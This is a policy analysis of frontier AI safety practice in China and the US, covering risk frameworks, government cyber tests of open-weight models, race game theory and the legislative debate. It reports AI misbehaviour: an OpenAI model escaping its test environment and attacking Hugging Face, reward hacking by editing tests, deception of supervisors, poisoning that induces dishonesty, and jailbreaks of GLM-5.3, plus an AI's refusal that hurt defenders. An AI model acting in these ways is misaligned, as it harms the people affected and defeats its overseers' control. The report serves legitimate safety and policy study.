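In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI published a more precise framework. It covers seven dangers: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception by the model, uncontrolled AI research by AI, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

The framework uses two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks a risk nobody should tolerate. A developer tests the model, compares the results with both lines and acts according to the zone the model falls into.

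| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

In the first round of tests, every recent frontier model fell into the green or yellow zone. That round came before models' hacking ability jumped in 2026, so its results can't be used to judge the newest models. In a later round, researchers used harder cyber tests and looked more closely at deception. They found that corrupting only 1% to 5% of the training data could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

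This framework supplies what the industry pledges lack, but it is voluntary. Paul Triolo, also writing for Asia Society, found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its findings influence whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

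### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia can test released models without their developers' permission. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor began with models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and covers four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, Concordia calculates a model's risk index from a score for what the model can do and a score for how safely it behaves. A very capable model can therefore get a lower risk index than a weaker one with poor safeguards.

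The first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest risk index any model had reached rose over a year by 31% for cyber attacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The results for individual model families are more informative, because one bad release can raise these record figures and later improvements can't lower them. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low for all four risks, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later improved for some risks, including cyber attacks.

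In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This roughly matches developers' incentives. Chinese developers can extend their censorship training to questions about weapons, but a model's tendency to deceive its supervisors is harder to train away, and no regulator requires developers to look for it.

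Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the monitor on 19 July and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Part of the rise may come from changes to the tests in the new version. But the risk index can also rise while safeguards improve, if a model's abilities grow faster than its protections.

### What testers found in Kimi K3

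UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The testers asked the model to exploit browser flaws and to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, an attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A well-protected public model should refuse both tasks.

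Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task. It scored 32% on the browser flaws, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. It also got further into the network than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of 32 on average.

These scores measure ability, not how often the model refuses. The testers didn't compare Kimi K3's safeguards with American ones, because they had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most those models could do. They also didn't test for help with biological weapons. Their narrower finding is still serious, because Moonshot had offered the public a model that would attempt a cyber attack when asked.

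Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests and can add filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users. The last three depend on the developer's control of access, so, as AISI points out, they are lost once the weights are released. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but someone with the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses. Good safeguards on an open-weight model may deter casual users, but they can't be relied on to stop a determined one.

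### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August was the clearest sign that a Chinese developer would delay a model over a severe risk. Zhipu introduced the model on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August because, it said, the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes the delay as two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

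*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Zhipu openly acknowledged in the documentation that hacking ability had grown faster than expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. Zhipu reported a score of 54.4% on the same browser test, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 score matches what the government testers measured, which is a reason to trust the new score.

According to 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about the same as its predecessor, and all of the improvement came from further training on the same base. A law that identified dangerous models by size alone would have missed this improvement.

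Zhipu also used the ability defensively. Working with more than ten security teams, including ones from Tsinghua University and Tencent, it found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. Zhipu has been reporting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so they can be fixed. This helps defenders, and also informs the Chinese state of weaknesses in software that other countries use.

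It is less clear what the delay achieved. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if open models look reckless, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable. But even if the true failure rate were well below 64%, the safeguards would still not be good.

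The licence adds little protection because it requires a security review only from organisations with more than 10 billion dollars in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service to others. A large cloud company would need a review, but a criminal gang would not. Zhipu's delay also didn't cover a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights it released at the same time as it announced the model (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026).

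### Moonshot's limits on hacking

Moonshot took a different approach in October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). For an open-weight model, this is better than training it to refuse, because restoring a missing ability is harder than removing a refusal.

The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published by Britain's AISI on 8 December, found that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't have to modify or trick it.

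Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to matter. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither could break into the hardest network. A successful attack cost about $42. The simulated networks had no people defending them, so Kimi might do much worse against a well-run company.

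Kimi K3.1 Pro may have been even better at hacking before Moonshot reduced its abilities, but only Moonshot can know. Anyone can download the reduced version, which matches a model that Anthropic keeps under restricted access.

The release also partly answers Webster's August question of whether Beijing would accept the open release of a model as capable as Mythos. Beijing allowed this release, although the commerce ministry's registration rule was already in force. But officials may not have known how capable the model was, because the British results came out a month after the weights and Moonshot had announced that it had curbed the danger.

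### ByteDance and DeepSeek

Two other companies made smaller changes, which Concordia covered in October. One of them, ByteDance, set up a new safety department. How much the department helps with severe risks will depend on whether it can delay a release that the rest of the company wants, and whether it works on anything beyond the content rules ByteDance must already follow.

DeepSeek disclosed how it reduces reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. For example, an agent might edit a test so that its faulty program passes. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because a model that learns to cheat its training may also learn to get around supervision. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to prevent it, since customers don't want an agent that only pretends to finish the work. Reward hacking is therefore one of the few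 safety problems a company is likely to work on without being told to.

### How American developers compare

American companies do better on most of the available measures, though not every American company does well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with a published policy on frontier risks, more than double the number a year earlier. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Zhipu and the American company xAI with sharing more about how they assess risk, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. Its reviewers still found that companies neglected important risks and that outside reviews were far from independent.

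The institute's next index, in July 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of them didn't answer the institute's survey: Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral. The grades are based largely on what companies publish, so a secretive company may score worse than its safety practices deserve. The institute also campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which includes keeping very capable AI under human control.

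| Measure | American developers | Chinese developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared their risk assessment process, December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Zhipu | Future of Life Institute |
| Did not answer the safety survey, July 2026 | xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Axios |
| Simple attacks on cyber safeguards | None worked on Claude | 64–100% worked on GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues |
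| Access to models with advanced hacking ability | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Zhipu and Moonshot published the weights | Fasano and colleagues; AISI |

The last row matters most. Anthropic gave trusted organisations time to repair their software before criminals had a similar model, and those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws. Zhipu gave defenders two weeks, much less time than Anthropic did.

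American developers have safety failures too. Asia Society reports that in July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an American model refused to help. So a company with a detailed safety policy can still lose control of a test, and strict refusals can hurt the people they are meant to protect.

### Whether voluntary practice can replace law

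Chinese developers took severe risks more seriously in 2026 than before, though no law required it. Each company still chose its own tests, judged the results and set the release date. Zhipu found an ability it hadn't planned for, which is the kind of warning sign a yellow line is meant to identify. The Shanghai framework would then call for control over who can use the model, but Zhipu released it to everyone after waiting two weeks.

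A company that delays a release on its own loses users to competitors that don't wait. 吕 reports that before the launch, a user asked Zhipu's founder on social media whether GLM still had a chance after the latest Kimi and Qwen models. A legal duty would hold all the companies back equally.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects is more relaxed about GLM-5.3. He thinks the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time to plan an attack, and an attack could easily go unattributed because someone who runs the model privately leaves no record with Zhipu.

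Voluntary practice is therefore a poor substitute for law, at least for open-weight models. Because users can remove these models' safeguards, a law that required good safeguards would also have to require tests of what the model can do without them, and let an official delay the release of the weights if the results were bad. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. China is unlikely to have a general AI law in force by then.

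## How a rival's choices change a government's reasons to regulate

A government outside China can regulate the companies that operate in its territory, but it has little power over a Chinese laboratory's decision to publish a model's weights. It has to decide how strict to make its own law without knowing whether Beijing will ever match it. A common argument in Washington is that if the United States regulates and China does not, the United States will lose the race and be no safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's version, that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

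*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view that a country should try to build AGI before anyone else. People who hold this view will usually oppose rules that slow their own country's developers and favour measures that slow foreign ones.

### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

1. China will leave its frontier developers free of rules on severe risks, whatever we do.
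2. If we regulate alone, our developers will fall behind.
3. Falling behind is a serious loss.
4. China's developers alone create as much danger as both countries' developers together.

If all four claims are true, a government that regulates alone gives something up and makes nobody safer. If regulation has no other benefits, the government shouldn't regulate alone.

The public debate is mostly about the first two premises. The first is a fair description of the present, since China's binding rules do largely omit severe risks, but it also includes the claim that nothing we do could change this. On the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that countries may face a trade-off between capability and safety measures, particularly if they think others aren't adopting comparable ones. The fourth premise gets much less attention, but the claim that we would be "no safer"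 depends on it.

### A game with two governments

Suppose two governments each decide whether to regulate their frontier developers. Leading in AI is worth 10 points, trailing is worth 0, and a tie gives each country 5. A country that doesn't regulate takes the lead over one that does. Each country loses 100 points in a disaster, wherever it starts. These numbers are arbitrary, but they let us see which assumptions matter.

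In case A, each unregulated country adds a probability x of disaster, so two of them make it 2x. If the rival regulates, the home government gets 5 by regulating too, or 10 − 100x by not regulating. If the rival doesn't regulate, the home government gets −100x by regulating, or 5 − 200x by not regulating. Whatever the rival does, staying unregulated gains 5 points of position and adds 100x points of expected damage, so the two choices are equal at x = 5%.

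Below 5%, neither government regulates, although both would gain if both did. At 3%, each gets −1 instead of the 5 it would get if both regulated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Above 5%, each government should regulate regardless of what the other does. At 8%, a government whose rival doesn't regulate gets −8 if it regulates and −11 if it doesn't.

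In case B, one unregulated country is enough to create the whole danger, so the probability of disaster is x whether one country or both go without rules. If the rival regulates, regulating is still the better choice when x is above 5%. If the rival doesn't regulate, regulating gives −100x and not regulating gives 5 − 100x, so regulating loses 5 points at any level of risk.

| What the governments do | Case A, x = 3% | Case A, x = 8% | Case B, x = 3% | Case B, x = 8% |
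|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regulate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the rival regulates | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Only the home government regulates | −3 | −8 | −3 | −8 |
| Neither regulates | −1 | −11 | 2 | −3 |

*Points for the home government.*

The "China will not stop" argument is therefore correct if one unregulated country creates the whole danger, and wrong if the risks add up and are large enough. In an intermediate case, where a second unregulated country adds half as much risk as the first, regulating is worthwhile when the risk is above 10%, even if the rival does not regulate.

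Even when one careless country is enough, the argument is weaker if the rival's choice depends on the home government's. At a risk of 8%, a rival that sees the home government regulate gets 5 points by following and only 2 by taking the lead. A government that moves first can then expect 5 points instead of −3. This assumes that the rival can see what the government does, which is more realistic for a published statute than for a secret research programme. The rival must also believe that the law is enforceable and take the danger seriously. If it thinks the risk is 2%, it will expect 8 points from taking the lead and won't follow.

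Which case is closer to reality depends on the danger. With loss of control, each developer's experiments could go wrong separately, so fewer careless developers mean fewer chances of disaster. If the only thing that matters is who builds the first superintelligence, one careless country is enough for disaster. With cyber attacks, the answer changes over time. Moonshot's open model took about five months to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's June model. Considering only these two companies, an American law could have kept that ability away from criminals during those months. Once anyone could download the Chinese weights, the same law would have achieved much less.

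### What regulating alone costs

When risks add up, the threshold is the position a country loses by regulating alone, divided by the loss from a disaster. Suppose a country that regulates alone loses 1 point instead of 5, so it gets 4 and its rival gets 6. If the rival regulates, the country gets 5 by regulating and 6 − 100x by not regulating. If the rival doesn't regulate, the country gets 4 − 100x by regulating and 5 − 200x by not regulating. In each case the two options are equal when x is 1%, so the threshold falls from 5% to 1%.

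How much a safety law reduces a country's lead depends heavily on what the law requires. If American developers lead by four to six months, a test that delays each release by two weeks takes away little of that lead, while an indefinite pause could take away all of it. A good argument against a pause may therefore be a weak argument against required testing.

When risks add up, a more damaging disaster also lowers the threshold. If the disaster means a loss of 1,000 points instead of 100, and regulating alone still means a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.5%. But when one careless country is enough to cause the disaster, a larger disaster gives a government no extra reason to regulate if its rival doesn't, because the damage is the same whether or not it regulates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race of this kind, in which players carry on however large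 the catastrophe. A supporter of regulating alone therefore has to show that doing so would make a disaster less likely, not only that the disaster would be terrible.

### What the published models add

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competing teams choose how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster, with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

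In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team reduces its safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67%. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero. If two teams at maximum enmity each learn their own capability, the chance also rises to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak reduces its safety further.

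These high risks result largely from the assumption that losing can be as bad as a disaster. A government that believed this about losing to China would accept almost any danger to stay ahead. In the worked game, by contrast, the harm from a disaster is ten times the benefit of leading.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend this model to two states and add luck. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances more. Knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer unless small leads are very decisive. In that case, two states that discover they are close drop their precautions. Their example is the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States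 rushed to build. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A government that overestimates its rival has the same reasons to neglect safety as one that is actually behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more. This seems to contradict the worked game because the two models combine risks differently. In the worked game, each country's carelessness adds its full share of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a weighted average of the two countries' safety, so when the loser's safety counts for more, each country has less influence over the average and less reason to be careful.

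The closest published match to case B, where one careless country is enough to put both at risk, is a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In its model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI. Exactly one gets there first, and if either accelerates, both suffer a fixed expected loss. With the numbers from the worked game, the paper's formula gives the same threshold of 5%. Below that threshold the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. Abraham and colleagues accept that the results would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

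In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until one builds AGI. Suppose the risk is 3%, too low for cooperation in a single round, and both countries have agreed to be cautious. A country that cheats gets 7 points instead of 5 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't arrive, the other country stops cooperating and the one that cheated can expect only 2. Leaving aside any income before AGI arrives, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 60% chance of arriving in that round. Caution is therefore easier to sustain in a long race than in a short one, provided each country can see what the other is doing.

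In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Their formulas give two thresholds when the rivals are equal, the winner takes all and technical uncertainty is low. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each should pause even if the other races.

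This last result is surprising, because only the winner's carelessness matters in their model. It arises because a state that pauses still has about an 18% chance of winning, and would win safely. The worked game gives a regulated country no such chance, which makes regulating alone look worse. But the 15% figure is a judgement drawn from surveys of researchers, and two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

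Several other writers reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, says cooperation becomes stable at a 10% risk of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. The post's author adds in a comment that if a loser's AI can also cause doom, pausing can be best whatever the rival does, which is also the worked game's result when risks add up.

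The players choose only once in all of these models except the repeated RAND game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, and if it is high, only restraint is. The firm that is behind adds no danger by catching up, and once it has caught up, it has the same reasons to stop as the leader. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but note that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

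Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging about monitoring. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough to stop. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop.

The most serious challenge to regulating alone comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of two countries in which domestic rules on the pace of development can raise global risk. In reality, this could happen if, for example, a careful leader slows down and a careless rival reaches the most dangerous technology first. It can't happen in the worked game, where a law never increases the danger. In the paper's model, mutual restraint benefits both countries.

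### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American parties also compete with each other, with a presidential election every four years. A leader who expects to be out of office when a disaster comes may count only part of its cost. If the leader counts a quarter of the cost, the threshold in the worked game rises from 5% to 20%. Chinese local leaders, whose superiors judge them on growth and jobs, have a similar reason to discount a distant danger.

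Falling behind a rival could also make a safety law hard to keep. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and reacted to their rival's last move. The game was short and covered only risks to the player, and the researchers had not planned the main analyses in advance. Still, a legislature could plausibly repeal a safety law soon after a Chinese model took the lead.

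A two-country game also leaves out the race between companies inside each country. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories going from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, when the laboratories race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a common limit on the share of compute they use to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one laboratory holds back, the benefit is much smaller because the others slow down only partly.

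The figures come from an illustrative scenario in which no foreign laboratories operate outside the common rule, so a national law would achieve less than the modeled rule. But it would bind all domestic competitors at once. The leading American developers are generally closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so American law could ease some of the pressure on them to hurry, whatever Beijing does.

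Copying also changes how much a country loses by regulating. In an extreme version of Gan's model, every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and all slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real developers keep many findings private, but Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation. To the extent that they depend on it, an American law that delayed releases would also delay them, and the United States would lose less of its lead than in the simple game. The effect would shrink as Chinese developers made more of their own advances.

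Finally, in these models, safety usually slows a developer down and brings it no benefit. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, notes that effective regulation can encourage users to trust and adopt AI. Tests for reward hacking, for example, also give customers a more reliable agent. If a country that regulated alone gained 1 point instead of losing 5, it would do better to regulate whatever its rival did, even with no risk of disaster.

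Companies would presumably run many such tests without a law, but buyers who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one may need an official result. The benefit is also probably smallest for severe risks, since a bank is unlikely to pay more for an agent that has passed a test on biological weapons.

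## How China figures in American and European debates on AI law

American technology companies told Congress that regulation would help China several years before frontier models existed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows the argument from then to the present. Transformer is not a neutral source, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, but most of the episodes it describes are on the public record.

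It is harder to tell whether arguments about China change decisions, because most politicians who use them against a rule had other reasons to dislike it.

### The 2025 Action Plan

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised six months earlier. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had hamstrung American companies and Biden hadn't asked whether China would do the same to its own. R1 gave Trump a better justification for a repeal he had already planned.

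The White House then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI named China more than 30 times in its reply and cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and finds similar language in Google's submission.

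The finished plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance". It calls for removing regulatory barriers and discourages states from regulating AI, much as the companies had hoped. Their submissions may have influenced it, but several of Trump's AI officials came from the same circle of investors and founders and would probably have written something similar anyway. The plan also gives CAISI, the government's testing centre, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, so worry about foreign rivals can lead to more testing as well as less regulation.

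### Attempts to stop the states

In 2024, California came close to enacting SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test frontier models for safety before release. Opponents argued on a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them.

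A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

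SB 53 most likely became law because it required less of developers than SB 1047. It left out the earlier bill's special liability rules and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Fear of China does not seem to have decided the outcome, since DeepSeek had narrowed China's gap with the United States after the first bill, which should have made SB 53 harder to pass.

According to Abiri, congressional supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate vote is a clear counterexample. Many Republicans cared more about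 their states' rights and protecting children online.

In December 2025 Trump tried again to block state AI laws, this time by executive order, and again cited a race with adversaries. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from some states. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned.

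### From Mythos to the White House accord

Within a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House was considering a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release, according to press reports cited in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) reported that in mid-May Trump said he and Xi had discussed possible guardrails for biological, nuclear and cyber risks. The US was still competing with China, but for a few weeks this did not seem to rule out new safety measures.

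The shift did not lead to compulsory testing. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Two days earlier Sacks, who had already left his post as AI "czar", had warned on television that overregulation could make America lose a lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

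The question returned on 12 September, when Amodei called for slower AI development. His main reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him.

Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but also wanted to keep the American advantage. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also attributes Trump's refusal to slow AI development mainly to the rivalry with China, and describes Congress as divided and inactive.

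China may well have been a real reason for Trump's refusal. Kimi K3, released in July, had made the American lead look smaller than it did in May. But Trump also said that critics were bringing up "things that won't happen", and if he believes that, he would have reason to reject new rules even without China. He later wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

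On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text mentions possible future laws and that Amodei called it only "a start".

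### The November dispute

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, this time proposing a law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main elements. Developers would have to assess risks, accept independent audits and let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block dangerous training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each step.

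Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make small custom models can't. This is a fair objection to a law that covers every developer, but it has much less force against one with thresholds like California's, which leave small developers out.

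His main accusation was about start-ups, not China. In September he had even told the chief executives that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want it. The remark was partly a taunt, but it is odd from someone who thinks every month counts, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink America's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department, Reason magazine reported in November. It has not become law.

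| Position | What it would require | How it deals with China |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | A voluntary accord | Win the race first |
| Sacks | Self-regulation by the companies | Avoid rules that could use up the lead |
| Amodei | Audits, waiting periods, government power to block | Keep chip controls and seek coordination with Beijing |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban and a pause | Sanders wants international cooperation |

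Amodei's position on China is the most detailed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he believes the United States can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, and he thinks this lead makes a safety law feasible. He explained why in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. If the two countries were neck and neck, he said, both would have good reason to keep pushing, and he worried about what this would do to American efforts to measure and restrict AI's risks.

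This view is coherent, but it depends on the lead being big enough to allow for the delays, and on a Chinese lead being a grave danger. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) says Amodei asserts the second claim more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

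The problem for Sanders is that an American ban would not bind Chinese developers, who would take the lead within months if they continued. The campaign group Pause AI answers this by asking mainly for a treaty that includes China. Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill event earlier in 2026 to call for cooperation that would restrain both countries. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

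### Europe and Britain

European politicians worry about China too, but they usually mention it together with the United States. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi described Europe as falling behind both countries in advanced technology and criticised the burden of its digital rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, the EU's general AI law.

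That November the European Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses by up to 16 months, to December 2027. AI built into regulated products would have until August 2028. The Commission's most practical reason was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The American government was also pressing for lighter rules. Vice President JD Vance had warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry.

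The EU had so many reasons to delay its high-risk rules that China's influence on the decision is impossible to measure, though it was probably small. The rules cover uses such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, so postponing them does almost nothing to help a European company catch up with DeepSeek. Similarly, the ten-year ban proposed in Congress would have blocked many state rules that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

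The postponement does not affect the rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

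On paper, these duties apply equally to European and Chinese companies that offer such a model in the EU, even if the weights are free. In practice, the Commission will find it easier to fine a company with European offices and customers than one that has only posted the weights online. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, Italians could still download the weights.

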